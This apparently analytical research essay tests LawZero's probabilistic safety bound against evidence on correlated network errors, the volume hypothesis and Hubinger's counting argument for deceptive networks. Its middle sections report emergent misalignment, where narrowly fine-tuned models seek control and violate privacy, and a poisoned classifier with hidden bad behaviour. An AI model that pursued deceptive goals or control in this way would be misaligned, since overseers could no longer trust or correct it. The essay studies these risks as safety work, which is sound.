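LawZero's bound multiplies R_shell, the largest dangerous fraction in any loss band at initialization, by C_bad, the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction. Errors that all point the same way could make either number large. In the chatbot example, Bengio and colleagues got a probability of 10^-20,000 by treating 10,000 errors as independent. That figure was only an illustration, but they similarly expect R_shell to be small because a harm that needs many errors should be much rarer than one that needs few.

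### One cause for many errors

Suppose that a single learned feature makes a network underestimate the risk at every critical turn. For example, the network might treat a calm tone as a sign of safety. If a fraction r of the predictors in a band have this feature, at least that fraction is dangerous, however many errors the harm requires. If the other predictors make each error independently with probability p, the fraction that makes all m errors is

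r + (1 − r) × p^m.

The table uses p = 0.01 and r = 10^-6.

| Errors needed | Fraction with independent errors only | Fraction with the shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 10^-20,000 | 10^-6 |

Requiring more errors beyond the first few makes almost no difference. A rate of one in a million is low enough only if C_bad, the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction, is small. If C_bad is 1,000, the bound rises to 0.1%, and if it is a million, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. A fraction of 10^-20,000 would remain negligible in both cases.

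The feature doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, because a harmful plan may not need every approval. Suppose the feature causes each error with probability 0.99. If the plan needs all 10,000 errors, the chance of getting them is only about 10^-44, which would restore much of the protection. But if 9,500 are enough, a predictor with the feature will almost certainly make enough errors, and the dangerous fraction is again about one in a million.

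Networks often get thousands of answers right for a shared reason. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. In one design, a typical random network that happened to label 600 training images correctly also labelled 75% of 10,000 new images correctly. If each new answer were an independent guess among the ten digits, the chance of scoring this well would be below 10^-5,000. The training images make this pattern of answers more likely, which they would not do for a harmful pattern. Even so, multiplying the probabilities of separate answers can underestimate the probability of a joint pattern by thousands of orders of magnitude.

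There is also some evidence that a network's errors are roughly independent. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues accurately estimated how often a network would get several test images wrong by multiplying the error rates for the individual images. But they sampled at most about a million networks in the relevant experiments, so they could check only combinations of errors that occur in more than about one network per million. With error rates of 1%, that means combinations of up to three errors. A shared cause present in one network per million would have appeared about once.

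A shared cause should also be easier for training to remove, because each training question that exposes it helps correct all the errors at once. If the cause distorts 1% of safety questions, a batch of 1,000 such questions will contain about ten that reveal it. It is most likely to survive if it affects only questions that almost never appear in training.

### When errors share a direction

Appendix B of the LawZero paper doesn't assume that errors are independent, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its estimate of how rare coordinated errors are can break down if harmful errors lie along directions that many predictors share.

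A small change to the spherical case, in which errors are equally likely to point in any direction, shows how sensitive the estimate is. Suppose there are 10,000 directions, and one of them represents the feature that lowers estimates of risk. On a perfect sphere, the chance that this direction contains at least a tenth of the squared error is about 10^-230. If errors along that direction are typically 33 times as large as errors along any other, the chance rises to about 30%. Half of those predictors would err on the lax side, so about 15% could be dangerous. (The formula printed in Appendix B makes the chances on a perfect sphere too small, because it reverses the two shares that it compares. For a tenth of the squared error to fall on 100 harmful directions, it gives about 10^-314, where the correct bound is about 10^-155.)

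Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that the region of weights giving nearly the same answers as a trained network is extremely stretched. They moved the network's weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before its answers changed noticeably. Estimating the region's volume from these distances usually gives a figure millions of orders of magnitude too small, because random directions tend to miss those in which the region extends furthest. The spherical case concerns answers rather than weights, so these measurements don't show that harmful errors lie along a stretched direction, but they do make it risky to assume that a loss band is close to a sphere.

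### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide the clearest examples of behaviours that change together. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

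The same paper cites work by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues, both from 2025, in which the effect appeared even with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small addition to a trained network's weights. A rank-1 adapter adds

b × (a · x)

to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned lists of numbers. The input determines the size of the addition, but the addition always lies along the same direction, b. Changing one layer along one direction was therefore enough to alter a model's behaviour on many topics.

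Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on evaluation prompts. They also varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. In that setting, coordinated misbehaviour was not rare among runs with similar training loss.

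Findings differ on how widespread the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models tended to have more severe misalignment (correlation 0.67). Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the narrow task.

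This is compatible with the failed search by Zhang and colleagues, since a run that stops early usually has a higher training loss. Misbehaviour could then be rare in one loss band and common in the next, and R_shell would reflect the band where it is most common.

These experiments are good evidence that a network's errors can share a cause, but much weaker evidence about how often that would happen in LawZero's predictor. The fine-tuning data contained bad behaviour, and if training included no questions on other topics, bad answers on those topics added nothing to the loss. LawZero's objective would penalize such answers. The models had also learned from human text how malicious people behave, so fine-tuning may have strengthened a pattern that was already present, although researchers still disagree about why the bad behaviour spreads so widely. LawZero would train its predictor from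 scratch and record most text as claims, but the predictor would still need to represent how malicious people behave in order to predict them.

### Whether training samples evenly

Even if dangerous predictors are rare in every band at initialization, the bound also depends on C_bad. Training routinely reaches networks that are almost impossible to find by chance. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. A rate of 10^-20,000 of dangerous predictors among all random networks would therefore not be reassuring, which is why the bound compares networks with the same loss.

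C_bad would be 1 if training always chose evenly from the initial distribution within each loss band. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a related idea, the volume hypothesis, which is that gradient descent finds solutions with a given test loss about as often as choosing the weights at random would. "Volume" is the share of the space of possible weights that a type of solution occupies.

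In one of the most detailed comparisons, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks to distinguish even digits from odd ones, stopping each when it labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. They recorded how each network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. They compared these labels with a million samples from a mathematical approximation of random networks that fit the training images.

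The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results from both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. If dangerous predictors behaved like these common solutions, C_bad would be about 10 or less.

The agreement was weaker for rarer solutions. About 2.3% of training runs ended in labellings that never appeared among the random samples. At most about 1,300 labellings can have appeared exactly once in those samples, so by a standard statistical estimate, the unseen labellings had a combined probability of at most about 0.13%. Training therefore produced them, as a group, at least 17 times as often as random sampling would. Some of this difference may come from the approximation. A million samples are far too few to test solutions as rare as LawZero expects dangerous predictors to be.

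Other researchers have sampled random networks directly. Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, used "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks performed about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. In a 2024 study using at most 32 training examples, Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check networks performed worse. The method soon becomes impractical as examples are added, since a network that guessed at random between two labels would fit 32 examples only once in about four billion tries.

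Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to 600 images using networks whose weights could take only two values. They used a random walk designed to spend equal time at each level of accuracy to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy for their basic design, counting only networks that labelled every training image correctly.

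| Training images | Digits: typical random network | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random network | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally shrinks as the training data grow, which is encouraging for LawZero. But even with 600 images, gradient descent reliably finds networks that are very rare among those that fit the data. The number of networks that fit the data falls steeply on either side of the typical accuracy.

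Training never used the test images, so it favoured a rare kind of network without any signal that directly identified that kind. LawZero's case for a small C_bad relies heavily on there being no such signal for danger. Test accuracy is closely related to the training accuracy that developers reward, while Bengio and colleagues expect danger to be related to the training signal only by accident. The digit experiment can't settle whether they are right, but it shows that an indirect relationship can be enough for training to favour a rare kind of network.

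### Errors that training corrects last

Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples parameters exactly according to their starting probability and loss, is probably false for real networks. One problem is that gradient descent corrects some errors much faster than others. In a bowl-shaped loss, an error in a direction with curvature h shrinks to e^(−ht) times its original size after training for time t.

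An extension of their example shows how this could make C_bad enormous. Suppose 9,999 directions have steepness 1 and one has steepness 0.01. The shallow direction represents a feature that lowers many estimates of risk, but mostly on questions that rarely appear in training. The error in each direction starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A predictor is dangerous if its error in the shallow direction is at least 1 on the lax side.

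After training for time 5, errors in the steep directions have shrunk to 0.7% of their original size, but the error in the shallow direction is still 95% of its original size. About 15% of the trained predictors are dangerous, compared with about 10^-49 of random predictors with the same loss. Dangerous predictors are so rare among the random ones because a dangerous error would account for about 2% of the total loss, while a typical random predictor has only about 0.01% of its loss in any one direction. C_bad would therefore have to be about 10^48, even though training never rewarded danger.

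Bengio and colleagues would call this an accidental correlation, but developers could predict it, because training corrects the errors that affect the loss least last of all. The example also supports LawZero's decision to give safety questions a minimum weight, which makes the shallow direction steeper, so training corrects the error there sooner. Without that weight, the shallow error would take 100 times as long to correct as the steep ones. Adding noise could in principle make training sample evenly, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks.

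Another of their experiments is more favourable to LawZero. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, then trained a "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region of weight space. If hidden bad behaviour generally takes up less space, training that lands in regions in proportion to their volume should rarely produce it by chance. However, the poisoned network occupied the larger region for much of training, until about 30,000 steps. It is also unclear how close the volume estimates are to the true values.

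### Counting dangerous and safe networks

Evan Hubinger has used a counting argument to support the opposite conclusion, that deceptive networks might be common. He argues that the intended goal is fairly specific, while almost any lasting goal could lead a network to behave well in training, so there are more ways for a network to be deceptive than to have the intended goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. The digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues illustrates their point. More than half of the 10^30 possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. If training were equally likely to produce any labelling, it would almost never produce a useful network. But the trained networks got fewer than two images wrong on average.

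Hubinger replied that a proper count must include all the ways to implement each solution. A simple rule can have far more implementations than a complicated one, because many details can vary without affecting it. This explains why networks generalize. The question is then whether deceptive goals are simpler to encode than honest ones. Belrose and Pope doubted that arguments about the length of idealized programs apply to neural networks.

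On either view, a count means little unless it is weighted to reflect what training does. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) showed how much the starting distribution can matter. They trained ten-layer networks on rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, and all the networks fitted their training examples perfectly. When the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the networks usually learned simple rules. With a standard deviation of 8, they learned more complex rules and did much worse on unseen inputs if the correct rule was simple.

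The objection to Hubinger's count applies equally to counting in favour of safety. The figure of 10^-20,000 assumes that errors are independent, and the spherical calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely. LawZero's theorem formally avoids this problem because R_shell uses the actual initial distribution and K_μ corrects for that distribution in Appendix B. But nobody has measured R_shell or K_μ for a real system, so the expectation that they are small still depends mainly on counting. Sceptics have no measured rate either, and a possible shared cause doesn't show that r is large.

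An online discussion shows how far such counts can differ. *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* estimates how many goal-directed systems that predict people well would stay honest on important questions. It guesses that 10% of human concepts are social, 5% of those concern cooperation, 5% of those concern honesty, and an AI devotes 3% of its concepts to human ones. Multiplying these guesses gives about one in 130,000. A reply argues that honest predictors might be simpler, because a malicious one has to work out the correct answer before deciding whether to give it, and removing the rest of its reasoning would leave an honest predictor.

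### Experiments that could change minds

Researchers could test whether errors share a cause by measuring how the rate of coordinated errors changes as the number of errors grows. They could train several million small predictors on problems with known posteriors and choose a harmless pattern of errors, such as underestimating the chance of rain in many coastal towns. Among predictors whose losses fall within a narrow range, they would count those that make two, four, eight or sixteen of these errors together.

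If 10% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, about 1% should make two, one in 10,000 should make four, and one in 100 million should make eight. If instead one in 10,000 made all eight and the same fraction made all sixteen, that would be strong evidence of a shared cause, and LawZero would need to base its estimates on how common such causes are. If the fraction kept falling as independence predicts, sceptics would have less reason to worry that shared causes are common. But testing a million predictors in the band could not rule out a cause present in fewer than about three per million.

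To estimate C_bad for the same pattern, researchers would also need random predictors with the same loss. The random walk used by Pakman and colleagues could generate them for small networks, although their longest run took 645 hours for a network with about 150,000 weights. The most informative version would make the relevant questions 100 times rarer in training. If the bowl-shaped example is a good guide, trained predictors should have the pattern much more often than the random ones. If the two rates remained close even then, LawZero's expectation of a small C_bad would have much better support.

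Emergent misalignment needs a different test. Researchers could train a predictor from scratch on data sorted as LawZero proposes, then train it further on wrong answers about one narrow subject, mixed with correctly answered safety questions from some other subjects. They would then check its risk estimates on subjects left out of this further training. If those estimates stayed accurate, the results from chat models would be much weaker evidence against the design. If the estimates became too low together, the errors would have a shared cause, and multiplying their rates would be misleading.
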